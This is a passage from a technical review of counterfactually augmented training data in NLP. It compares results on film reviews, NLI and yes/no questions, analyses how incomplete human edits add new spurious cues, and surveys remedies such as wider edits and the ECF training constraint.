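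Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in language understanding no single word should predict the label at all. "Amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't rely on it, because it also occurs in sarcasm and after negations. By that standard, the edited reviews make one problem worse, because editors often inserted "amazing" to turn a negative review positive, which strengthens the word's link with the positive label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this strict requirement with the usual causal one, which counts a correlation as spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. The correlation between "amazing" and the positive label wouldn't be spurious by the causal test, since reviewers choose the word to express their opinion. The case for CAD depends on accepting something like the causal test.

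The same reasoning seems to suit background edits, because an animal is easier to separate from its background than its shape is from its texture. Shape and texture share the same pixels, so someone who wanted to change a cat's outline and leave its fur exactly as it was would have to decide how that fur would look on a differently shaped animal.

The model also assumes clean edits, which change the robust features and nothing else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses violations of this assumption in training data for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. A language model improves or worsens an answer in one respect, such as accuracy, while trying to keep everything else the same. Because spurious properties may also change, the method adds pairs that match the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties, since neither answers it.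 Any preference the reward model still has between the two must come from something irrelevant, and training on the ties reduces it.

Image generators can make a worse mistake and change only the spurious part. The training method in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) starts from a classifier and generates edited images that are supposed to belong to another class. A "teacher", either a person or a program, then checks whether the feature that determines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the image to the training set with its original label, to teach the classifier to ignore whatever did change. Otherwise, it discards the image. This reverses the practice with film reviews, where the researchers kept only the edits that flipped the label.

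A program that edits text may also have to infer an input's context before editing it. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, analyse an abstract machine that edits each input based on a guess at its most likely context. They show that training on its output may leave a classifier dependent on the context, and they describe a language task where the resulting classifiers are not robust on OOD data. Human editors who flip the label but leave the genre alone don't need to guess the genre, an advantage that the linear model assumes.

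The last assumption is that the model is linear. In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount to the score whatever the other features are, so "horror" must have a single weight, and balanced data make that weight zero. A neural network can use combinations of features. If edited reviews are recognisable, it could learn to count "horror" as negative in reviews that look original and positive in reviews that look edited. That rule would fit the combined training set well, but the network would still count "horror" as negative in new, unedited reviews.

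Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained classifiers to tell edited reviews from originals because of this possibility. BERT succeeded, so the information needed for such a rule is present, at least in reviews, but this doesn't show that networks trained on CAD use it. The same question arises for images whenever a generator leaves detectable marks on the pictures it edits, and those marks may be easier to detect than a paid editor's choice of words.

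## What training on the edited data gained

In the first experiments, Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 3,400 film reviews, half of them seeds and half edited versions, with classifiers trained on 3,400 ordinary IMDb reviews. The classifiers trained on edited data were usually more accurate on reviews from other sources. The training sets were the same size, so extra data can't explain the difference. Later researchers also matched the sizes but changed the task, the test data or the pretrained model, and the advantage shrank or disappeared.

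### The 2019 results on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier. The SVM and Naive Bayes were linear bag-of-words models. The other three were a recurrent network trained from scratch, a recurrent network built on ELMo (an early pretrained language model), and BERT. They tested each one on 488 ordinary IMDb reviews and on the edited versions of the same reviews. These are the accuracies for the SVM and BERT:

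| Training reviews | SVM, ordinary test | SVM, edited test | BERT, ordinary test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 seeds | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both together (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 ordinary | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 ordinary | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 ordinary and 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

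The SVM trained only on edited reviews did badly on ordinary ones, just as the SVM trained on seeds did badly on edited ones. This fits the theory, because "horror" mostly goes with praise in the edited reviews, and a classifier trained on them alone learns the spurious cues in reverse.

Training on ordinary and edited reviews together gave good accuracy on both tests. Compared with training on the same number of ordinary reviews, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by 1.4 points for the SVM and 1.7 for BERT, but rose by 1.1 to 3.7 points for the other three classifiers. The linear model with unlimited data doesn't predict this rise, because in that model the classifier loses a useful cue and gains nothing in return on familiar data.

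Adding ordinary reviews helped less on the edited test than adding edited ones. BERT scored lower on that test after training on 19,000 ordinary reviews than after training on 3,400 reviews that included the edited ones. Naive Bayes's score fell from 47.3% with 1,700 ordinary reviews to 42.8% with 19,000, as one would expect if the extra reviews contained the same irrelevant cues and strengthened the model's reliance on them. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,700 edited reviews to the 19,000 ordinary ones, BERT gained 5.6 points on the edited test and lost nothing on the ordinary test.

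These gains are large, but the same pool of workers edited both the training and test reviews, following the same instructions. A classifier could improve on the edited test reviews by learning what those workers tend to change, so results on unedited text are better evidence.

Kaushik and colleagues tested the classifiers on three outside sources: Amazon reviews of products in six categories (beauty, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software), Twitter posts from a 2017 research competition, and Yelp reviews. BERT trained on the augmented set scored 85.1% on Amazon, compared with 80.0% for BERT trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews. On Twitter the scores were 82.9% and 79.3%, and on Yelp 89.4% and 85.3%. Across the five classifiers and three sources, training on the augmented set gave higher scores in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon, where training on ordinary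 reviews scored 0.7 points higher.

Some of the other gaps were very large. Naive Bayes gained 15.7 points on Amazon, and the recurrent network trained from scratch gained 16.8. But those two models had scored only about 66% on Amazon with ordinary reviews, so they had the most room to improve.

### The same comparison on balanced test sets

In the follow-up paper, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time using outside test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, unlike those in the first paper. They left out ELMo. The table gives the augmented set's advantage over 3,400 ordinary reviews, in percentage points, for the 2019 paper and then the follow-up.

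| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 2.4, then 4.8 | 5.3, then 3.7 | 5.8, then 3.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 15.7, then 4.3 | 9.3, then 8.7 | 12.1, then 4.0 |
| Recurrent network | 16.8, then 2.5 | 13.4, then 7.5 | 8.2, then 1.7 |
| BERT | 5.1, then 3.3 | 3.6, then 10.2 | 4.1, then 2.3 |

Training on the augmented set again gave better results in all 12 comparisons, but the average advantage fell from 8.5 points to 4.7. The advantage shrank in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

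Balancing the test sets probably explains most of the change for Naive Bayes. Its scores on the IMDb tests are identical in the two papers, so the model itself seems not to have changed. When the Amazon test set was balanced, the model's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 74.3% with ordinary training reviews and fell from 82.6% to 78.6% with the augmented set. A classifier that scores higher on an unbalanced test than on a balanced one must be better at recognising the more common label. So the model trained on augmented data was better at the common label, and the one trained on ordinary reviews was better at the rare label. Part of the original 15.7-point gap came from this difference, which had little to do with spurious words.

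The recurrent network's results are harder to interpret because its design changed too. The second version represented each word with 300 numbers instead of 50, switched to self-attention to combine the words, and trained with a lower learning rate. Its smaller gaps could come from any of these changes or the balanced tests.

BERT's gap on Twitter grew because its score after training on ordinary reviews fell from 79.3% in the first paper to 72.6% in the second. Its score after training on the augmented set barely changed, from 82.9% to 82.8%. In the second paper, BERT trained on only the 1,700 seeds scored 76.4% on Twitter, so doubling the amount of ordinary data apparently lowered its score by almost four points. An unlucky training run is a more likely cause of that drop than having more reviews, so the 10.2-point gap deserves little weight. The other 11 gaps average 4.2 points.

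The follow-up also compared the human edits with the output of four style-transfer programs, which rewrite a text to change its sentiment while trying to keep its content. Kaushik and colleagues paired the seeds with the programs' versions and again trained on 3,400 reviews in total. They write that training on these program-edited sets often beat training on the same amount of ordinary data, but in their table the program-edited sets did better in 8 of 48 comparisons (four programs, four classifiers and three outside sources). Human edits beat every program for every classifier on every source. With BERT on Yelp, the human-edited set scored 86.6%, ordinary reviews 84.3%, and the four program-edited sets between 77.1% and 84.7%. The programs date from 2017 to 2020 and are far weaker than current language models, but the comparison shows that flipping labels with poor edits can be worse than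 collecting ordinary data.

### Sentence pairs

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several combinations of seeds, edited pairs and ordinary SNLI pairs. They tested it on ordinary SNLI pairs, pairs with an edited premise and pairs with an edited hypothesis.

| Training pairs | Ordinary pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses | Both edited sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 seeds | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% | 49.6% |
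| 8,300 seeds and edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% | 64.3% |

On edited pairs, training on the seeds plus 6,664 edited pairs gave accuracy 11.7 points higher than training on the same total number of ordinary pairs. It also beat training on the full SNLI training set, which is about 60 times larger. On ordinary pairs, its accuracy was 4.3 points lower than the same-size control's. Adding the edited pairs to the seeds raised accuracy on ordinary pairs by only 1.3 points, while adding a similar number of ordinary pairs raised it by 5.6.

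Most of the advantage on edited pairs comes from the edited premises, where it is 20 points. On edited hypotheses it is only 3.5 points, and training on half a million ordinary pairs works better than training on the augmented set. The edited premises keep a classifier from guessing the label from the hypothesis alone, which training on ordinary SNLI does not discourage.

BERT trained only on pairs with edited premises shows how much this design matters. It scored 50.6% on ordinary pairs, about 22 points below BERT trained on half as many seeds, whereas BERT trained only on edited hypotheses scored 71.9%. The edited-premise set leaves out the seeds, so each hypothesis in it appears only with the two labels it didn't have in SNLI. Hypotheses containing "nobody", for example, are usually contradictions in SNLI, so in this set they would almost always be labeled entailment or neutral. BERT presumably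 learned to treat such words as evidence against their usual label, which is a bad rule for ordinary pairs.

As of 2019, training on the edited sentence pairs had helped on edited test data but not on ordinary test data. Both test sets came from SNLI or edits of it, so it was still unknown whether the training helped on NLI text from other sources.

### Testing on MNLI with a same-size control

Huang and colleagues tested this on the three training sets introduced earlier: the 1,700 seeds, the 8,300 seeds and edits together, and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They drew the ordinary set five times so that the result wouldn't depend on a single sample. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, 20 times on each training set, randomly choosing the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples the model sees between adjustments) and the random seed each time, and compared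 the median scores.

The main test was the roughly 20,000 validation pairs of MNLI, which cover more kinds of text than SNLI's photo captions. RoBERTa trained on the augmented set did better on these pairs than RoBERTa trained on the seeds alone, but no better than RoBERTa trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

Huang and colleagues suggest that this gain came from more varied language. Adding the edited pairs to the seeds roughly doubles the number of distinct four-word sequences, from 21,500. But the evidence is only a correlation across three training sets, and accuracy doesn't closely follow variety. The augmented set has only about 70% as many distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences as the ordinary set, and 77% as many distinct words, yet the two scored about the same.

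MNLI may also be an easier test than it looks. Its creators collected hypotheses much as SNLI's creators did, by paying workers to write one for each label. The two groups of workers probably fell into similar habits, so a classifier that guesses from the hypothesis could still gain some accuracy on MNLI. In the linear model from the previous section, complete edits lower accuracy whenever the spurious cues carry over to the test data. Even if the MNLI score is unchanged, training on the edited data could therefore have a small benefit that would show up on a dataset less similar to SNLI.

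Huang and colleagues also used harsher tests, and the edited data showed no clearer benefit on them. One collection of automatically generated pairs has six categories, including antonyms, numerical reasoning, spelling errors and word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Another, from the GLUE benchmark for language understanding, covers word meaning, sentence structure, logic and background knowledge. In most of these categories, training on the augmented set and on the ordinary set of the same size gave similar results. On a further collection, built so that shared words mislead the model, every model got less than 3% right, too low to distinguish the training sets.

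The exception was the negation pairs, on which models trained on the augmented set did worse than models trained on the ordinary set or on the seeds alone. A program had added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in these pairs. The phrase doesn't change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, but it contains "not", and SNLI writers often used negation to write contradictions. Huang and colleagues speculate that the editors did the same, which would have strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. This result is particularly awkward for the method, because the edits were meant to remove models' reliance on such cues and here seem to have increased it.

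Khashabi and colleagues had already found a similar result for yes/no questions. Training on their edited BoolQ clusters gave little benefit when the training sets were the same size and an edit cost as much as a new question.

### How much data, and which pretrained model

Joshi and He tested whether the effect of augmented data depends on the size of the training set. They trained RoBERTa on increasing amounts of the augmented NLI set and compared it each time with RoBERTa trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples, again testing on MNLI. The augmented data gave better accuracy only when the training sets had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With more examples, accuracy with the augmented data levelled off, while accuracy with the ordinary data rose to match and then exceed it.

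In another experiment, with 1,400 training examples, Joshi and He found that training on edited pairs of all types together worked better on MNLI than training on ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues found no such advantage with 8,300 examples. Joshi and He point out that their set was only part of the one Huang and colleagues used, so both results can be right.

They explain the pattern by what each new example adds. A new ordinary pair adds a new scene and perhaps a new reason for its label, while an edited pair helps only with the kinds of feature that editors change. At first the edits make a few of these features very clear, which helps when the model has seen little else. After a few thousand examples, the ordinary data has covered a wider range of features.

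For BoolQ, Joshi and He tested on part of MultiRC, a set of questions whose answers require several sentences of a passage. They measured F1, a score that accounts for both the answers a model misses and the ones it wrongly gives, because one of the two possible answers was more common than the other in the test set. With about 1,000 training examples, the edited questions did about as well as ordinary ones. With more edited questions, F1 fell. Joshi and He suspect that the model became too specialized to the particular kinds of edit in the BoolQ set.

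The figure of 2,000 shouldn't be read as a general threshold, because it comes from one NLI dataset, one model and one outside test. The augmented film reviews still had an advantage with 3,400 examples. A sentiment classifier may have less to learn. Words such as "excellent" work for films, restaurants and toasters, so a few thousand pairs might cover much of what it needs, while the reasons one sentence follows from another are far more varied.

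Joshi and He also compared pretrained models. They fine-tuned each model five times on augmented and on ordinary NLI data and tested it on MNLI. These are the average accuracies, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary SNLI data | Augmented data |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.7% (0.3) | 60.2% (1.0) |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% (1.2) | 70.0% (1.1) |

They conclude that edited data help less when the pretrained model is better. The evidence is fairly solid for RoBERTa, whose 3.8-point loss is about three times the variation between runs, but weak for BERT, whose 0.5-point gain is within the noise. The table gives no good evidence that augmentation helped either model.

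Results also depend on which ordinary examples end up in the control, and repeated runs don't capture that variation. In an appendix, Joshi and He replaced their sample of 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples with five other samples, and the baseline's accuracy on edited pairs fell from 67.8% to an average of 64.9%. With training sets that small, a different sample can shift a comparison by as much as the effect under study.

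The choice of pretrained model mattered much more than the choice of data. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised accuracy on MNLI by 14.1 points with ordinary data and by 9.8 points with augmented data. This fits Kaushik and colleagues' suggestion that pretraining data already includes text in which the spurious patterns don't hold.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Whether editing "helped" depends on what one compares it with and where one tests it. BERT's results on film reviews make this visible, because the follow-up paper reports scores for all three training sets on the same tests. (The SVM would be a worse example. Kaushik and colleagues give its accuracy on ordinary reviews as 80.0% in one table and 87.8% in another, both after training on the 1,700 seeds.)

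| Training reviews for BERT | Ordinary IMDb | Edited IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 seeds | 87.4% | 82.2% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 83.7% |
| 3,400 seeds and edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| 3,400 ordinary | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |

Models trained on the augmented set scored higher on all five tests than models trained on the seeds alone. This comparison is useful to someone who has 1,700 labelled reviews, can't get more, and wants to know whether to pay for edits. However, it doesn't separate the effect of editing from the effect of having more data. On Amazon, the augmented set gained 7.1 points over the seeds, but adding 1,700 ordinary reviews gained 3.8, so only the remaining 3.3 points can come from the editing itself.

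Comparing the edited data with the same number of ordinary examples separates the effect of the editing from the effect of having more data. For film reviews, the edited data usually still gives some gain on text from other sources. For natural language inference (NLI), Huang and colleagues found that the edited data improved results on MNLI over the seed examples alone, but not over the same number of ordinary examples.

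The measured gain depends as much on the test data as on the baseline. With training set size held equal, training on the edited data raised BERT's score by 9.0 points on edited IMDb reviews, 3.3 on Amazon reviews and 2.3 on Yelp reviews, but lowered it by 1.7 on ordinary IMDb reviews. For sentence pairs, it raised the score by 11.7 points on edited pairs and lowered it by 4.3 on ordinary ones. Edited tests measure whether a classifier responds to the changes that editors make, as a good classifier should. But they are not a sample of the text a classifier will be used on, so an improvement on them may not carry over to that text.

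Some recent work blurs the distinction between edited and natural test data. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), a study of edited examples in several languages, counts human-written counterfactuals as out-of-distribution data. They differ from the original training examples in that they have been edited, but they come from the same source, and a model trained on edited examples has already seen a very similar distribution.

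### Retests with newer models

The accuracies above are for BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019. Researchers still train on edited examples, though language models now write most of them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the benefit over training on the original data alone.

*Truth or Twist?* (2025) fine-tuned BERT on 500 original examples and compared it with BERT fine-tuned on the same 500 plus edited versions of them. *iFlip* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline and tests on both ordinary test data and human-written counterfactuals. Neither baseline controls for the larger size of the augmented training set.

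*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) also reports a larger gain on edited tests than on ordinary ones. Its classifiers judge the opinion about each aspect of a thing separately, such as the food and the service at a restaurant. Adding examples edited by a program to the original data raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% on the ordinary test and from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited pairs, a gain about ten times as large. With edits made by simply prompting a language model, without the paper's checks, accuracy on the same pairs was 68.7%. The results resemble those for BERT in 2019, when adding edits to the seeds raised accuracy by 1.1 points on ordinary reviews and by 12.9 on edited ones.

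*CoBA* (2025) made a somewhat stricter comparison, training BERT and three newer models (DeBERTaV3, T5 and ModernBERT) to test its own machine-made edits against other ways of adding examples. These included the human-edited data from 2019 and back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase with the same label. Comparing against paraphrases at least rules out that any extra text would work as well, but a paraphrase repeats its original much as an edit does, so it is a weaker control than new ordinary examples.

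The largest model in these studies gained little. *Macro* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on two multilingual classification datasets, with and without machine-edited examples, and tested it on the ordinary test sets. Fine-tuning on the original data already gave most of the improvement over the untuned model, which left little room for further gains. Adding examples edited by the paper's own method improved accuracy on both datasets, while adding those from a competing method lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the edits, and the earlier style-transfer results also suggest this. But its baseline, too, was the original data alone, so it remains unclear whether even the good edits helped a model of this size more than the same number of new examples would have.

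## Narrow edits and the new cues they add

In the linear model, a classifier trained on edited data makes full use of the robust features only if the editor changes every one of them. Editors of real text rarely do, because a sentence usually has several features that bear on its label, and a person who must make as few changes as possible will change one and stop. Joshi and He trace much of the weak performance on outside data to this habit. They also show that when many editors make the same few kinds of change, those changes become misleading cues.

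### One changed verb

In one example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", and the new hypothesis contradicts the premise.

A Naive Bayes classifier sets each word's weight by comparing how often the word occurs with each label. In this pair, "two", "children" and "lady" occur once with each label, so their weights are zero and only the verbs count. Given the same premise with the hypothesis "The three children near the lady are eating something", the classifier predicts "entailment" because the verb is "eating". The correct label is "contradiction", because there are two children. Ordinary training data include some pairs in which a number decides the label, so a classifier trained on them might have learned to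 use numbers.

The number is a robust feature, but in the edited pair it follows the same pattern as "horror" in the edited reviews. A classifier cannot learn from the data whether an editor left a word alone because it was irrelevant or because another edit was enough to change the label.

### Half an edit in the four-feature example

In the linear model's four-feature example, the robust features have averages of 0.6 and 0.8 and the spurious ones 0.8 and 0.6. If an editor changes only the first robust feature, the other three features have no correlation with the label in the combined data. Training then gives the first feature a weight of 0.6/1.36, or about 0.44, and the other three, including the second robust feature, a weight of zero.

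Joshi and He define a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its score and that of an ideal classifier, which uses every robust feature and no spurious ones. In their test data, the spurious features are unrelated to the label. The table also gives each classifier's accuracy when the spurious features keep their relation to the label, lose it, or reverse it.

| Features edited | Weights | Error | Accuracy: relation kept | Relation lost | Relation reversed |
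|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.27, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.167 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| First robust feature | 0.44, 0, 0, 0 | 0.235 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Second robust feature | 0, 0.49, 0, 0 | 0.110 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Both robust features | 0.30, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Editing only the first feature makes the classifier ignore the spurious features, which is the aim of CAD. But the classifier ends up further from the ideal than one trained without edits, because it loses the stronger of its two good cues. Editing only the second feature brings the classifier closer to the ideal. Either incomplete edit is far better than no edit if the spurious relation reverses, but far worse if the relation still holds.

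### How much of the signal the edits must cover

Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a condition under which incomplete edits are worse than no edits. As in the example, it assumes that the squared averages of the robust features and those of the spurious features each sum to 1. Let *a* be the edited features' share of the robust total, which is 0.36 if only the first feature is edited and 0.64 if only the second is. According to the paper's appendix, incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits whenever *a* is below $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$, or about 0.767.

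By that rule, editing only the second feature should also do harm, because 0.64 is below 0.767. But the direct calculation in the table shows that this edit lowers the error from 0.167 to 0.110.

The discrepancy comes from one step in the proof. To expand the squared difference between the two scores, the appendix needs the average product of each edited robust feature with each unedited one, and it sets these products to zero. They aren't zero, because both features follow the label. In the example the average product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The error for incomplete edits in the appendix, and the error with the missing products put back, are:

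$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a}{1+a}-a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

The two formulas agree when the editor changes nothing of value (*a* = 0) or changes everything (*a* = 1), which may be why the mistake is easy to miss. Between those points, the first formula is too large. Setting the second formula equal to 1/6, the error without edits, gives a threshold of 0.5.

Two other measures also give a threshold of 0.5. When the spurious relation is lost, the classifier trained on incomplete edits is more accurate than the one trained on unedited data exactly when *a* exceeds 0.5. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares the directions of the classifiers' weight vectors, using a different training rule, and its formula also gives 0.5 under the same assumptions. The proposition's point survives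 the correction, but incomplete edits do harm over a narrower range than originally stated.

The threshold also depends on how strong the spurious features are. If their squared averages add up to *s* instead of 1, the same algebra shows that incomplete edits are worse than no edits when the unedited part of the robust total is larger than *s*/(1 + *s*). Editors can therefore miss up to a fifth of the robust signal when the spurious features are weak (*s* = 0.25), and up to four-fifths when they are strong (*s* = 4). So even narrow edits should help on badly biased data, but on mildly biased data they are more likely to remove something useful.

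Editors of real datasets don't always change the same feature. If they change a robust feature in a share *p* of the pairs, its average link with the label in the combined data falls to *p* times its original strength. A feature that they change in one pair out of ten keeps a tenth of its link, whereas ordinary data would preserve all of it. Adding more pairs from editors with the same habits doesn't change *p*, which fits how accuracy on MNLI levelled off as Joshi and He added edited data.

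Fan and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why CAD works better for sentiment than for NLI. They argue that editors change most of the few features that determine a review's sentiment but miss many of those that matter in NLI.

### Training on one edit type and testing on another

To look for the same effect in real text, Joshi and He needed to know which robust feature each edit had changed. They had sorted the SNLI and BoolQ edits into six types, and they used an edit's type as a proxy for the feature. The types are rough. A phrase replacement can change almost anything, and some edits fit two types, so they set an order of precedence.

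For NLI they built a training set for each of the three commonest types, with 700 seed pairs and 700 edits of that type. The same-size control had 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa five times on each set and tested it on every type separately. The average accuracies were:

| Trained on | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Number | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
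| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Models trained on word replacements or insertions scored about 4.5 points above the control on the edit type they were trained on, but mostly below it on other types. RoBERTa trained on insertions scored 67.8% on word replacements, 7.4 points below the control. It was 14 points below on negation, though that gap is uncertain because the test has only 80 examples. Only phrase replacements transferred fairly well, which Joshi and He attribute to the breadth of the category.

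In 11 of the table's 15 comparisons on an edit type missing from the training set, the edited data did worse than ordinary data. That count depends heavily on which examples the researchers sampled. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with five other samples, and the edited data did worse in only 4 of the 15. All four involved the model trained on insertions, which again trailed on word replacements (71.1% against 75.1% for ordinary data) and negation (57.8% against 66.8%).

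Joshi and He say that most of the trends hold in the repeat, and training on word replacements or insertions did still help most on edits of the same type. But the stronger claim, that training on one type makes a model worse on other types than ordinary data would, is well supported only for insertions. Insertions may be unusually narrow. Adding a detail to a hypothesis tends to make it neutral, so a model trained on many such edits could learn to detect extra detail and little else.

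The share of edits in the training set also matters. When only a tenth of Joshi and He's 7,000 training examples were edits, the model trained with insertions scored 80.4% on word replacements, slightly above the control's 79.9%. Its advantage on insertions also shrank, to less than a point. The large amount of ordinary data seems to keep the model from specialising in one type of edit.

Results were better on BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions. Training on edited questions alone did no better than guessing, so the researchers put 683 edits of one type into a training set of 9,427 questions and compared this with training on the complete ordinary set. Adding word replacements raised accuracy on every other type of edit, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on changes of number. Across the three types used for training, models trained with edits beat ordinary training in 10 of 12 comparisons on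 unseen types. Both losses, of about 2 to 3 points, came from the model trained on negation, probably the narrowest of the three types.

Joshi and He also varied the number of edit types while holding the size of the NLI training set at 1,400 examples. They started with insertions and added one type at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and with all the types included it passed that of the same-size control. This is the most direct evidence for the diversity explanation, since extra data can't account for the rise. However, insertions transferred worst in the other experiments, so part of the gain may have come from diluting them. Starting from phrase replacements would have been a harder test.

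### Cues that editors put in

Lack of variety also creates new cues in the data or strengthens existing ones. If editors turned every entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by inserting "not", a classifier could do well by looking for "not" and ignoring the premise. The actual edits have a mild version of this problem.

Joshi and He counted the labels of all hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't". Contradiction was already the most common label in the seeds, and adding the edited pairs increased its share. Kaushik and colleagues' word lists point to the source. "No" was among the ten words editors inserted most often when turning entailment into contradiction, but it isn't on the list for turning entailment into neutral. The editors had picked up the original SNLI writers' habit of using negation to write contradictions. Negation makes up only about 3% of the sorted NLI edits, but negation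 words are presumably rare enough in hypotheses for a few hundred edits to change the label proportions.

RoBERTa's accuracy fell on two tests where this cue is misleading. The first uses pairs that Huang and colleagues also used, with a meaningless phrase containing "not" at the end of each hypothesis. The second uses MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word but isn't a contradiction. Standard deviations across runs are in brackets.

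| Training data | Added-phrase pairs | MNLI pairs with negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 57.5% (4.6) | 63.3% (3.8) |
| Augmented set of the same size | 49.6% (1.5) | 55.7% (4.2) |

The drop is nearly 8 points on both tests. That is only about twice the variation between runs, but the two results agree with each other and with what Huang and colleagues found.

Word overlap is a second cue. In SNLI, a hypothesis made up almost entirely of words from the premise is usually an entailment. Among hypotheses with more than 90% of their words in the premise, the edited data had an even larger share of entailments than the seeds. In an example from Kaushik and colleagues, the premise describes a woman washing dishes on a river bank, and the hypothesis that she "washes dishes in the river while camping" is neutral. The editor made it an entailment by deleting "while camping". Deleting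 whatever the premise doesn't mention is often the quickest way to make a hypothesis follow from it, and it also increases the word overlap between the two.

The overlap finding is weaker than the one for negation because it rests on label counts alone. On a test designed to expose reliance on overlap, models trained on ordinary data and models trained on augmented data both got less than 10% of the non-entailment pairs right. With accuracy that low, the test could hardly have detected it if the edits had made the problem worse.

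Joshi and He think the difficulty is fundamental. An editor can change an underlying property, such as the action or the number of people, only by changing words, and those words form patterns of their own. More careful instructions might vary the patterns but couldn't remove them.

The last kind of cue shows that a text has been edited. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Kaushik and colleagues' two linear models, which ignore word order, reached 67.4% (SVM) and 69.2% (Naive Bayes), compared with 50% for guessing. This means that much of the difference is in vocabulary, which fits with how often editors used "bad", "great" and "amazing".

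For sentence pairs, BERT scored 64.8% on edited premises and 69.7% on edited hypotheses. Both scores are too close to the 66.7% for always answering "edited" to be strong evidence that editing left a trace, perhaps because a single sentence gives a classifier less information than a whole review.

The trace does harm only if a classifier uses it to switch between different rules for originals and edits. Good accuracy on both kinds of test review can't rule this out, because a classifier that switched would also do well on both. Results on Amazon and Yelp reviews are more informative. Those reviews are unedited, so a switching classifier would apply its rules for originals and gain nothing from the edits. In the 2019 paper, BERT gained 5.1 and 4.1 points on them over the same-size control, and it gained less on the follow-up's balanced test sets. These gains suggest that BERT wasn't only switching.

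### Wider edits

Joshi and He suggest two remedies. The first is to have a language model fill in different masked parts of a text and pay people to label the results, so that the edits change more features. The second is to change the training method so that the classifier relies less on the edited features.

Several later methods follow the first suggestion. *CORE*, which cites Joshi and He's finding as its motivation, trains a search model on a small set of human-written counterfactuals, uses it to retrieve naturally occurring text, and gives that text to a language model as material for the edit. The variety comes from the retrieved text, so nobody has to list the edit types in advance. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives up minimal editing and generates looser counterfactuals that can differ from the seed in several ways. This gets round the coverage problem,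 but larger edits leave less text the same under both labels, and it is this unchanged text that weakens the link between spurious words and the label.

*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) applies the idea to images. It estimates how strongly pairs of attributes go together in the training data and generates counterfactuals for any of those attributes, which in principle allows edits of every robust feature. But it requires a list of each image's attributes, so it can't vary a feature that nobody has listed.

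Work on detecting sexism and hate speech gives some independent support for wider edits. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, sorted edits by type and found that models did better with a diverse set, or with edits that acted directly on the concept being detected. In a follow-up, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found that combining edits aimed at the concept with more general ones reduced classifiers' unintended bias.

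### Training constraints against "myopia"

Fan and colleagues took the second route. They kept the human edits and changed the training. They call the neglect of unedited robust features *myopia* and propose an algorithm, ECF, which adds two penalties to the usual loss. (The name stands for extracting more complete causal features.)

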